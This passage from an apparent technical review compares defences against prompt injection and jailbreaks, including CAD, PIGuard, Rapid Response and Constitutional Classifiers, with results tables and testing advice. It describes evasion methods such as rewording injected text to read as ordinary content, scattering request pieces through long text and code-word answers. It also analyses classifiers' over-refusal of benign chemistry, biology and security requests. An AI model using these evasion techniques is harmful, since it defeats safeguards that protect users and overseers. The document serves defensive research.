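| Segment | 57.1% | 53.8% | 22.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% |
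| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Progent | 62.0% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.5% | 6.1% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| CAD (α = 0) | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |

Several filters that did well against the fixed attack text did much worse once the attacker could revise it. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose the most for PIGuard and nearly tripled for DataFilter. In one case that Ma and colleagues traced, PIGuard removed the fixed text, which addressed the agent directly, but did not remove the revised text, which read like the ordinary contents of the document.

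The attack success rate against PromptLocate and Segment fell when the attacker adapted. This happened because Ma and colleagues require the final text to differ from every text the search started with, even when one of those works better. A real attacker would use the text that works better, so the higher of the rates before and after adaptation is the better estimate.

CAD was the only one of the eleven defences that kept the adaptive rate below 10% on both benchmarks and still completed a fair share of AgentDyn's tasks. On AgentDojo alone, Progent did about as well, with somewhat higher clean utility, but its adaptive rate may be misleadingly low. Progent and DRIFT each consult a second language model, and Ma and colleagues ran the attack search with a cheaper one than they used in the final test. Their results for both defences match those in the table case for case, so the same mismatch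 between models probably affects the rates here.

The comparison omits ROPE, a stronger defence that Ma and colleagues also tested. ROPE traces where each sensitive value in an agent's action came from and blocks the action if the value came from untrusted text. Of the defences that stopped most static attacks on AgentDyn, only ROPE did so without a large loss of clean utility, and the adaptive search had little success against it. ROPE also needs no examples of attacks. Ma helped develop both ROPE and CAD, so an outside comparison of the two would be useful.

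### Two ways to make reworded attacks

To harden CAD, Liu and colleagues trained the small network for three more passes through the data with the loss

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{adv}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the error on the original examples and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error on the altered attacks. The altered attacks have no weight at α = 0 and 5% of the weight at α = 0.05.

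The first source of altered attacks is a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rewrote each attack three times in each of seven styles. It received the surrounding document as context and an instruction to keep the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues produced these paraphrases once, before training, without trying any of them on the detector. The paraphrases are real sentences, but they were not chosen to target CAD's weak points.

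The second source uses no language. It applies the attack step from the formula of Mądry and colleagues to the numbers $x$ that represent a malicious sentence:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(x + \delta),\, 1\big)$$

The network $g_\theta$ gives the probability that the sentence is malicious, and the correct label is 1. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change to each number within a quarter of the average size of the numbers in its half of $x$. The search takes a single step from a random starting point and is repeated for each batch of examples, so it is always run against the current detector. But the changed numbers may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

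The two sources gave similar results at low α. At α = 0.01 on AgentDojo, clean utility was 50.5% with paraphrases and 49.4% with perturbed numbers, and adaptive attacks succeeded 3.8% and 4.2% of the time, respectively. The results differed more at higher values. At α = 0.1, training on paraphrases stopped every adaptive attack but left clean utility at 24.6%. With perturbed numbers, clean utility was 44.0% and 1.9% of the attacks still succeeded. The perturbations may reduce clean utility less because they stay close to the original attack, whereas a paraphrase can closely resemble the benign sentences around it.

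Liu and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that older methods from adversarial machine learning, including some with mathematical guarantees, could be used against injections. The results support using perturbed numbers as a substitute for paraphrases that is easier to produce. A guarantee would be weaker than it sounds, because it would cover only sentences whose encodings stay within the limit $\epsilon$, and an attacker can write one whose encoding does not.

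### What each setting costs

The next table gives the results of training on paraphrases, again with GPT-4o-mini.

| Setting | AgentDojo, clean utility | AgentDojo, adaptive ASR | AgentDyn, clean utility | AgentDyn, adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| α = 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| α = 0.001 | 58.81% | 8.09% | 27.78% | 10.41% |
| α = 0.005 | 57.14% | 6.58% | 26.67% | 8.33% |
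| α = 0.01 | 50.48% | 3.83% | 26.11% | 6.47% |
| α = 0.05 | 41.69% | 0.00% | 3.33% | 1.64% |
| α = 0.1 | 24.58% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.23% |

Most of the protection on AgentDojo comes from the detector itself. Trained without any reworded attacks, CAD cut the adaptive attack success rate from 52.5% to 8.0% and lowered clean utility by about eight points. Adding reworded attacks to the training data removed the remaining eight points of attack success but lowered clean utility by another 16 points.

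Liu and colleagues write that reaching 0% on AgentDojo sacrifices "only modest utility". At α = 0.05, the agent completed 28% fewer tasks than with plain CAD and 37% fewer than with no defence. Its completion rate was slightly below PIGuard's 44.5%, and Ma and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with CAD's, list PIGuard among the defences that substantially reduce utility. Even under attack, the agent completed fewer user tasks at α = 0.05 (32.8%) than with no defence (42.1%), although the undefended agent also carried out the attacker's instructions half the time.

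Two other models lost more clean utility. Training at α = 0.05 again stopped every adaptive attack on AgentDojo, but clean utility fell from 61.6% without a defence to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 82.3% to 42.7% for Qwen3-235B. On AgentDyn, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 26.11% of the tasks at α = 0.01 but only 3.33%, or two tasks out of 60, at α = 0.05. Liu and colleagues tried no values between 0.01 and 0.05, so a somewhat lower α might have stopped every adaptive attack on AgentDojo with a smaller loss of utility.

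A weight of 5% or 10% on the paraphrases probably has such a large effect because the detector already classified the original examples accurately before this stage. Those examples then contribute little error, so the paraphrases, many of which the detector gets wrong, can dominate the training even at a low weight.

As with prompt filters, attacks are so rare that even a small increase in α leaves many more ordinary tasks unfinished for each extra attack it stops. Suppose one task in 1,000 encounters a planted instruction and the AgentDojo rates hold. Over a million tasks, raising α from 0.005 to 0.01 would stop about 28 more attacks and leave about 67,000 more ordinary tasks unfinished, or roughly 2,400 for each additional attack stopped.

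### Why α = 0 is hard to compare with the rest

Clean utility on AgentDojo was 57.6% at α = 0 and 57.14% at α = 0.005, but these results are too uncertain to show that a little adversarial training leaves clean utility unaffected. Liu and colleagues trained plain CAD four times from different random starting points, and its clean utility varied with a standard deviation of 4.81 points. Their 95% interval is 57.6% plus or minus 7.66 points, which includes even the 50.48% at α = 0.01.

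The hardened detectors look far more stable, with zero-width intervals at several settings, but their runs are not independent in the same way. Each setting has three training runs, and every run starts from the same copy of plain CAD. The intervals therefore measure variation from the extra training but not from the choice of starting copy. This makes comparisons among positive values of α more reliable than comparisons with α = 0. The steep falls between α = 0.005 and α = 0.1 are far too large to be training noise.

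The figures for α = 0 may come from a single run rather than an average over four. Every score for one part of a benchmark matches a whole number of tasks or attacks in one run, such as 9 of 16 banking tasks, 14 of 21 Slack tasks and 10 of 20 travel tasks. Averages over four runs would rarely all do so. If 57.6% comes from one run, the score could easily have been five points higher or lower in another.

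The problem is more serious on AgentDyn. Clean utility fell from 36.7% at α = 0 to 27.78% at α = 0.001, where the attacks carry only a thousandth of the weight, and adaptive attacks succeeded slightly more often. The drop might have come from the three extra passes of training, which plain CAD did not get. Liu and colleagues did not train a control for three more passes without attacks.

The 36.7% may also be too high. Liu and colleagues varied the probability threshold at which plain CAD deletes a sentence, and clean utility on AgentDyn was 18.3% at a threshold of 0.25, 36.7% at 0.5 and 23.3% at 0.75. A higher threshold deletes fewer sentences, so utility should not fall between 0.5 and 0.75. If the true figure is nearer 25%, light adversarial training barely reduces clean utility on AgentDyn, but plain CAD loses much of its lead over PIGuard and DRIFT there.

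The same doubt applies to the evidence for using context. Leaving out the user's request lowered clean utility on AgentDyn from 36.7% to 28.3%, and leaving out the surrounding sentences lowered it to 16.7%. The second drop is probably real, but the first could disappear with a fairer baseline. On AgentDojo, leaving out either made little difference.

### Little cost in banking, a steep one on GitHub

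The averages combine kinds of work that the filter affects very differently. The table reports results for the filter trained on paraphrases, with attack success rates measured under adaptive attacks.

| Kind of task | Clean utility, no defence | α = 0.005 | α = 0.05 | ASR, no defence | α = 0.005 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 67.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Slack | 76.2% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 55.2% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
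| Travel | 65.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% | 35.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| GitHub | 65.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 12.8% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Shopping | 35.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Daily life | 40.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 73.0% | 15.2% | 0.7% |

With the strict setting in banking, the agent completed nine of the 16 tasks, as many as with no defence, and the adaptive attack never succeeded. On GitHub, the same setting reduced the agent's completed tasks from 13 out of 20 to one, and a few attacks still got through. Liu and colleagues recommend a high α for banking and one near zero for GitHub.

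They explain less of the loss on travel tasks, which accounts for much of AgentDojo's average loss. The detector's training data included travel documents, so unfamiliar material can't be the whole explanation. The amount of text a task depends on may matter more. If a filter wrongly deletes each benign sentence with a probability of 2%, a task that needs five particular sentences keeps them all 90% of the time, and one that needs 50 keeps them all 36% of the time. Reading a bill is closer to the first case, and choosing a hotel from many descriptions and reviews is closer to the second.

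GitHub and shopping tasks are also difficult because they include legitimate instructions from third parties. Training on attacks that read like ordinary text presumably makes the detector more likely to delete these instructions too. Even at α = 0.005, the agent completed only one shopping task in 20.

Choosing α by domain requires a test set that resembles the operator's own traffic, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that each agent does one kind of work. A general assistant that both pays bills and books hotels would need to switch detectors based on something an attacker can't influence, such as the user's request.

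### Are six rewrites enough?

Ma and colleagues measured how their attack on PIGuard improved with more rounds. It succeeded 26.0% of the time on AgentDojo after two rounds, 28.0% after six, and 30.8% after twelve. (The 28.0% and the 26.7% reported with CAD describe the same attacks, but one pools all the cases and the other averages the three kinds of task.) The success rate on banking and Slack tasks had levelled off by the sixth round, while most of the gains on travel tasks came later.

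Six rounds therefore show that PIGuard is weak, but not how weak it is. There is no such curve for CAD. The question is more pressing there because CAD's rates are low, and a search that rarely succeeds gets little feedback and may need more attempts to find a text it can improve. Other automated attacks make many more attempts. *Learning to Inject* (2026) allows 260 trials for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, whereas AutoDojo tries about six new texts.

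The attack is limited by more than the number of rounds. When Ma and colleagues let the attacking model see which individual tasks an attempt had succeeded on, its success rate against PIGuard on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. But telling it why each attempt had failed and showing it the filter's internal scores lowered the overall rate from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model then wrote texts that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent, the same conflict that limited the adaptive attack on GuardT2I. A more skilful attacker might balance the two aims better. Two rival attacks that train an attacking model also improved against nearly every defence when Ma and colleagues gave them their full published budgets.

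At α = 0.05, none of the 389 attack cases succeeded in any of the three training runs. Those cases contain only 21 different attacker goals, each combined with many user tasks, so they are far from 389 independent attempts. They do show that α = 0.05 defeats this attacker at this budget on AgentDojo, but the same attacker still succeeded in 1.64% of cases on AgentDyn, where the material was unfamiliar.

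A longer search might work best where the user lets a document decide what the agent does, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded in 54.2% of such cases (there were only 24) and in 17.3% of those where the user had spelled out the whole task. CAD detects sentences that are out of place, so it might miss an extra item that fits in with the rest of a to-do list. Liu and colleagues do not report CAD's results separately for these tasks.

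## Rapid Response and Constitutional Classifiers: training on machine-made attack variants

Liu and colleagues prepared CAD's reworded attacks in advance, starting from attacks that a language model had invented. A company that runs a public chat model can also use real attacks, because people constantly try to jailbreak its model. It can wait for a new jailbreak, copy it and retrain its filter, but the first attackers get through. Generating attacks beforehand and training on those can stop the first attackers too, provided that the generated attacks resemble theirs.

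Both methods train a filter on thousands of machine-made attacks, and the filter may also block harmless requests that resemble them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published refusal rates for such filters on its own live traffic. Few research teams could measure refusal rates on live traffic.

### Copying an attack once it has appeared

Attackers have publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore propose spotting new jailbreaks quickly and blocking the whole family of similar attacks. One observed jailbreak is too little to train on, so a language model summarises the strategy behind it and applies that strategy to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants for each strategy.

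Rapid Response tested six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and conversations that approach a forbidden subject step by step. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by the guard model Llama Guard 2. The tests also included an altered version of each strategy, such as a different cipher, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a jailbreak after it stops working.

Five defences used the variants in different ways:

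- Guard fine-tuning retrains the guard model on the variants and an equal number of benign prompts.
- Regex has a language model write text patterns that match the variants, and blocks any prompt that fits one.
- Embedding trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts.
- Guard few-shot shows the guard the five known attacks most similar to the incoming prompt.
- Defence prompt adds text to the user's prompt that neutralised a similar attack.

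The percentages and the regex figure below apply after the defence had seen one example of each strategy.

| Defence | Same strategies | Altered strategies | Refusals of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | ASR down 99.6% | ASR down 93.6% | Smallest increase |
| Regex | ASR down more than 15-fold | Much weaker than on the same strategies | Increased |
| Embedding | ASR down | Much weaker than on the same strategies | Increased |
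| Guard few-shot | ASR down | Held up better than regex and embedding | Increased |
| Defence prompt | ASR down | Sometimes better than on the same strategies | Increased |

Regex patterns match particular wording, so it makes sense that altered attacks got past them more easily. The retrained guard must have learned something more general.

The variants contributed a lot to this. As a control, Peng and colleagues repeated the one observed example until the training set was just as large. Attacks of both kinds then succeeded against the retrained guard 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% after training on 1,000 variants. A more capable language model also wrote more useful variants, but the effect was smaller. The attack success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily in between.

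The small increase in refusals is less impressive than it looks. After retraining the guard, Peng and colleagues reset its threshold so that it would refuse as many prompts as before. They took the benign prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, an open collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to that collection. The WildChat prompts had also passed two filters for inappropriate content, which probably removed many of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The test therefore shows little about how the retrained guard treats such prompts, including those a crime novelist might write.

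Some of the variants were harmless. In one failure shown by Peng and colleagues, the language model kept the jailbreak's framing but wrote a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. The training sets were about as large as the number of variants generated, so such failures apparently stayed in, labelled as attacks. A guard trained on many of them learns to block the framing whatever the request.

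Rapid response also depends on detecting the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can recognise harmful answers after users have received them. Detecting attacks this late may be enough when each success does little harm or when an attacker needs a long series of answers, but not when a single answer could cause a catastrophe.

### Writing the rules before the attacks arrive

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep chat models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because a non-expert would need detailed and correct help with most of the many steps in building such a weapon.

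The method starts with a "constitution", written lists of restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes obtaining and producing the agents, and the permitted list includes school chemistry, common medicines and the properties of household products. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for both lists, and another model removes any refusals.

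The developers then transformed both harmful and harmless examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, putting them into known jailbreak formats or combining these changes. They also added ordinary benign text from contractors. If the policy changes, the company can edit the lists and generate new training data. More training data, more kinds of transformation and larger classifiers generally raised the share of attacks caught at the same false positive rate.

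One classifier reads the user's prompt. A second reads the answer as the chat model writes it, and after every token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. In a test with about 10,000 attacks, the system stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of cases.

### Three versions and three refusal rates

Sharma and colleagues built three versions, and their best-known results come from different ones.

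| Version | Test | Result | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four kinds of weapon | People paid to break it | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports | About 44% refused |
| Improved version, all four kinds of weapon | Sample of prompts from the first test | Lower ASR than the prototype | About 1.74% wrongly refused |
| Chemical weapons only | Machine-made jailbreaks | ASR down from 86% to under 5% | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

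In the hardest test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, offering up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. They estimate that 183 actively took part and spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, the best report contained five, and the best participant got six across all their reports.

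A filter that refuses 44% of all traffic is too strict to use as a product. That filter withstood the thousands of hours of human testing, but the small effect on users, 0.38 points, was measured on a much more lenient version. Nobody put the lenient version through the same human test, although the machine-made attacks used to test it included techniques missing from its training data and some designed to get past classifiers.

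The most successful reports often relied on adversarial rewording, which Sharma and colleagues believe mostly exploited the grading. A language model gave points for technical details that also appeared in an unguarded model's answer, so a long and fairly general answer could score well without being much use to a weapon maker. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty for the first generation of classifiers had turned up one universal jailbreak. The paper counted none, so this one may have come from another round.

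The 0.38-point figure is also imprecise. It represents 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 0.6%. The two classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running the chat model. Nearly all of the added cost came from reading prompts, because the average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens.

### Harmless requests in attack-like wording

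Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmful requests in jailbreak wording and 1,000 harmless ones in plain wording. A filter can classify every example correctly by blocking whatever sounds like a jailbreak, without recognising harm. It will then block a teacher's request to set up a role-play about the French Revolution. If the set also contains 1,000 harmless requests in jailbreak wording and 1,000 harmful ones in plain wording, the same rule gets only half the examples right, so the filter has to learn what separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

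*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a training set that includes all four combinations. The researchers mined jailbreak tactics by hand and with GPT-4, then applied them to both harmful and harmless requests. The jailbreak training data for Irpan and colleagues' over-refusing model contained no disguised harmless requests, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

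Sharma and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, though it varied the subject of the harmless examples more than their wording. They trained the chemical weapons classifiers with and without the examples generated from the permitted list, keeping the pool of ordinary benign text in both cases. Including the generated examples improved robustness by more than 40%.

Harmless training examples help a filter catch attacks, probably because developers choose the threshold to keep false positives below a limit. If a classifier gives harmless chemistry prompts high scores, it needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. Good hard negatives in the training data lower the scores of harmless prompts, so the developers can set a lower threshold.

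Sharma and colleagues also removed parts of the list one at a time. The classifiers got worse when the list omitted harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, or harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as how to run a phishing scam. The classifiers were supposed to pass that last group because another safeguard was meant to stop it.

Hard negatives help only if their labels are right. The developers also had a language model invent long, multi-turn attacks. Classifiers trained on every attack that had drawn a harmful answer refused too much, so the developers kept only the attacks whose answers matched an unguarded model's answer to the original question. Peng and colleagues apparently did not check their variants this way. To balance the remaining attacks, the developers added a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international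 law bans chemical weapons.

For the chemical weapons version, they dropped this source because its supposedly benign examples were too similar to the restricted categories and made the training data noisy. A language model asked to write benign requests close to the boundary may produce some that the policy forbids.

In one case the developers deliberately targeted style, training the classifiers to block any attempt to set up a cipher or other coded communication, regardless of its content. This is a reasonable precaution, because a classifier cannot detect harmful content in text it cannot decode. But someone inventing a cipher for a children's treasure hunt may also get a refusal.

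### What made the second version cheaper

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by looking for ways past the first version. They found that attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that make sense only next to the prompt. Both tricks exploit the use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. They also make the chat model less capable. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

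The remedy was an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with its prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now processed the answers.

A two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. In the cascade, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes the roughly 10% it flags to a larger one, so it can raise many false alarms without bothering users. However, even without a cascade, the updated large classifier used only a third as much compute as the exchange classifier, so much of the saving came from newer models and better engineering.

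The largest saving came from replacing the small classifier with a linear probe. While a chat model writes, it computes thousands of numbers for each token at each layer, and the probe reuses them. If $\psi_t$ stands for these numbers at token $t$, the probe's score is

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

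Such a cheap classifier could easily raise false alarms over single words. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot condemn an exchange. They also had to deal with a mismatch in the labels. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange while it is still unfinished. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% suspicion during the shared opening. They used a weighted loss instead:

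$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score, $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, $y$ is the label and $\ell$ is the usual classification error. The constant $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If an exchange has scores of −4, −4 and 4 at three points, the last point carries 99.9% of the weight. The probe can therefore give low scores in a harmful exchange until the harm appears, with little penalty. A single confident false alarm dominates the loss for a harmless exchange, which suits a filter that ends the answer at the first flag.

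In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The decision then rests on a weighted average:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

According to Anthropic, this adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the chat model. The next table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

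| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly places less of a burden on benign prompts than the first version, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. If it were no more robust than the first version, testers would still have about a one in seven chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

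Universal jailbreaks offer some further evidence. Participants found four that got answers to all eight questions from the rebuilt first version, and none against the final system in about 1,736 hours. But the paid participants also found none against the two-stage cascade, and experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### How far refusals really fell

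Anthropic's announcement gives the final system's refusal rate as 0.05%, an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. In that comparison, the final system also refuses more often than the two systems before it.

The two figures for the first version come from different set-ups. Sharma and colleagues measured 0.38% with classifiers for chemical weapons and allowed up to 5% false positives on single-question WildChat prompts. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system for all four kinds of weapon and set the thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. Most of the announced drop therefore came before they added any new ideas, and the stricter limit on refusals is a likely cause.

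The final figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The system ran in shadow mode, labelling exchanges without blocking them. Anthropic describes the result as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted every flagged exchange, including any real attacks. Since nearly all traffic is presumably benign, the false positive rate can hardly be above 0.05%. It could be much lower, because the published rate doesn't separate mistakes from real attacks among the 500 flags per million exchanges.

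Most users would hardly notice a rate this low, and it is far below what the other defences achieved on their benign test sets. The restricted subject helps keep the rate low, because few people ask a chatbot about anything close to nerve agents. A filter for violence or sexual content would receive far more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Users in chemistry, biology and security

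The filter could block only 0.05% of all exchanges and still block one in ten of those about laboratory chemistry or biology. This would happen if these made up one exchange in 200 and accounted for all the blocked exchanges.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in the chemical weapons version.

| Benign test set | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
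| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, written at graduate level | 26.05% |

The rates for Claude.ai and WildChat count only refusals beyond those of the chat model itself. The chat model refused 3.6% of the WildChat chemistry conversations on its own, so the classifiers nearly doubled refusals in those conversations. On GPQA's graduate-level questions, the refusal rate was almost 70 times the rate for ordinary traffic. These are exam questions, so a working chemist might be refused less or more often, but the rate for ordinary traffic clearly doesn't apply to such a user.

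Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers made these mistakes because they were poor at advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them at the same level of robustness. If so, the problem should shrink as models improve, though efforts to build filters that use less compute may work against this. Cunningham and colleagues found that the linear probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though each was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In the final system, the probe supplies more than half of the score for the exchanges it escalates.

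The blocking of harmless prompts has affected biologists most directly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, because the company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked requests go to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so users get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a new classifier reduced switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's own tests. The developers had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail and retrained the classifier on new examples.

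The post doesn't give the switching rate before or after the change. If nearly every biology request switched models at launch, an 85% reduction would leave roughly one in seven still switching. Health questions and coursework should benefit most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

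Many of these blocked requests would not count as false positives. Anthropic's policy restricts "dual-use" work, which can serve good or bad ends, so blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus is correct under the policy. The company also blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin. A developer can lower its false positive rate by restricting more requests, because the rate counts only those that the policy allows.

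Better training data will not fully solve this, since a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may type the same sentence. Anthropic has therefore set up a verification programme that also gives life scientists access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards. Under the programme, whether a request is allowed depends partly on who sends it, not only on its wording.

There is less evidence for security work, where a tester looking for a weakness to repair may ask for the same code as an attacker. In tests of cyber-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. Those refusals come from the model's own training, not from a classifier, so they show only that the same trade-off exists in security work.

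The average refusal rate in traffic can also fall without any improvement in the filter, because people in any of these groups who keep getting blocked may move to another service, which removes their requests from the traffic. A test set of real requests from biologists and security testers, kept the same for each version of the filter, would avoid this problem.

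## How to test a tailored defence against an attacker who adapts

Testing each version of a filter on the same benign prompts makes the versions comparable, but reusing the same attacks is misleading because real attackers change their methods once a defence stops them.

### Why a defence does best against the attack it copies

A tailored defence learns from examples of one attack, so testing it on more examples of that attack mostly measures how well it learnt them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns against testing only with the training attack, even if it was the strongest one known. Once a model has been tuned against one attack, another probably works better. AdvUnlearn fits this pattern, since the test attack succeeded up to twice as often when the training attacks took a different form from it.

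If the attack used in training is weak, adding a defence can even make a model less robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences, nearly all of them for image classifiers. One, ME-Net, hides random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, it classified 32% of attacked images correctly, compared with more than 40% for adversarial training alone. The training attack was probably too weak to find the changes that hurt ME-Net most.

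Tramèr and colleagues bypassed all 13 defences, even though the inventors of nearly all of them had tested them with adaptive attacks. Often the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The same problem has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes stronger adaptive attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

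### What the attacker knows, sees and may spend

A test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim of robustness is hard to refute, because the defence's designers can dismiss any successful attack as one the defence was never meant to stop.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A new random number for each prompt meets both conditions, but AlcaTRAz's fixed punctuation rule might not, since a user who got the model to repeat its prompt could see where the punctuation was added.

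What the attacker sees depends on how the model is offered. Users of a hosted chat model usually see only the final answer, but anyone who downloads an image generator can see everything, so a white-box test is realistic. A defence that withstands a thorough white-box attack should also withstand attackers who see less, but one tested only against those weaker attackers may not withstand a white-box attack.

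The budget covers computing time and the number of attempts. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues likewise don't count a few days of computing as real protection. A hosted service can limit attempts by closing accounts. This may be a useful safeguard, but the tester should then state the limit and credit the result to the whole service rather than the filter.

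### Attacking the whole system

The attack must optimise for the attacker's goal. One of the thirteen defences pairs an image classifier with a separate detector for each class, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class flags it. The inventors' adaptive attack tried to fool the detectors for all the incorrect classes, although only the predicted class's detector affects the decision. Tramèr and colleagues targeted that detector, and accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% at the same false positive rate of 5%.

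The white-box test of AEGIS had a similar weakness, because neither of its goals rewarded producing a forbidden image. For a chat model, an attempt succeeds only if the prompt passes every filter, the model complies, and the attacker can use the answer. Scoring attempts on anything less may measure an attack that nobody would want to carry out.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace analysis of the particular defence. This conclusion also applies to search programs such as AutoDojo, which was used against CAD.

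### Comparing defences on equal terms

Testers should keep whole families of attack out of the training data, not only some examples from each family. For instance, they could test a filter trained on role-play and ciphers with conversations that move gradually towards a forbidden subject. The test attacks should also come from a different language model than the training attacks, because otherwise the filter may succeed by recognising one model's style.

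Testers should set filters to the same false positive rate before comparing their detection rates. If one filter catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of benign prompts, while another catches 80% and flags 0.5%, those figures alone don't show which is better. The tester should choose each filter's threshold on a separate set of benign prompts, then run the attacks, ordinary prompts and hard negatives through that same configuration. In the best-known results for Constitutional Classifiers, the robustness figure and the low refusal rate came from different versions, so the two figures together don't show that any single version achieved both.

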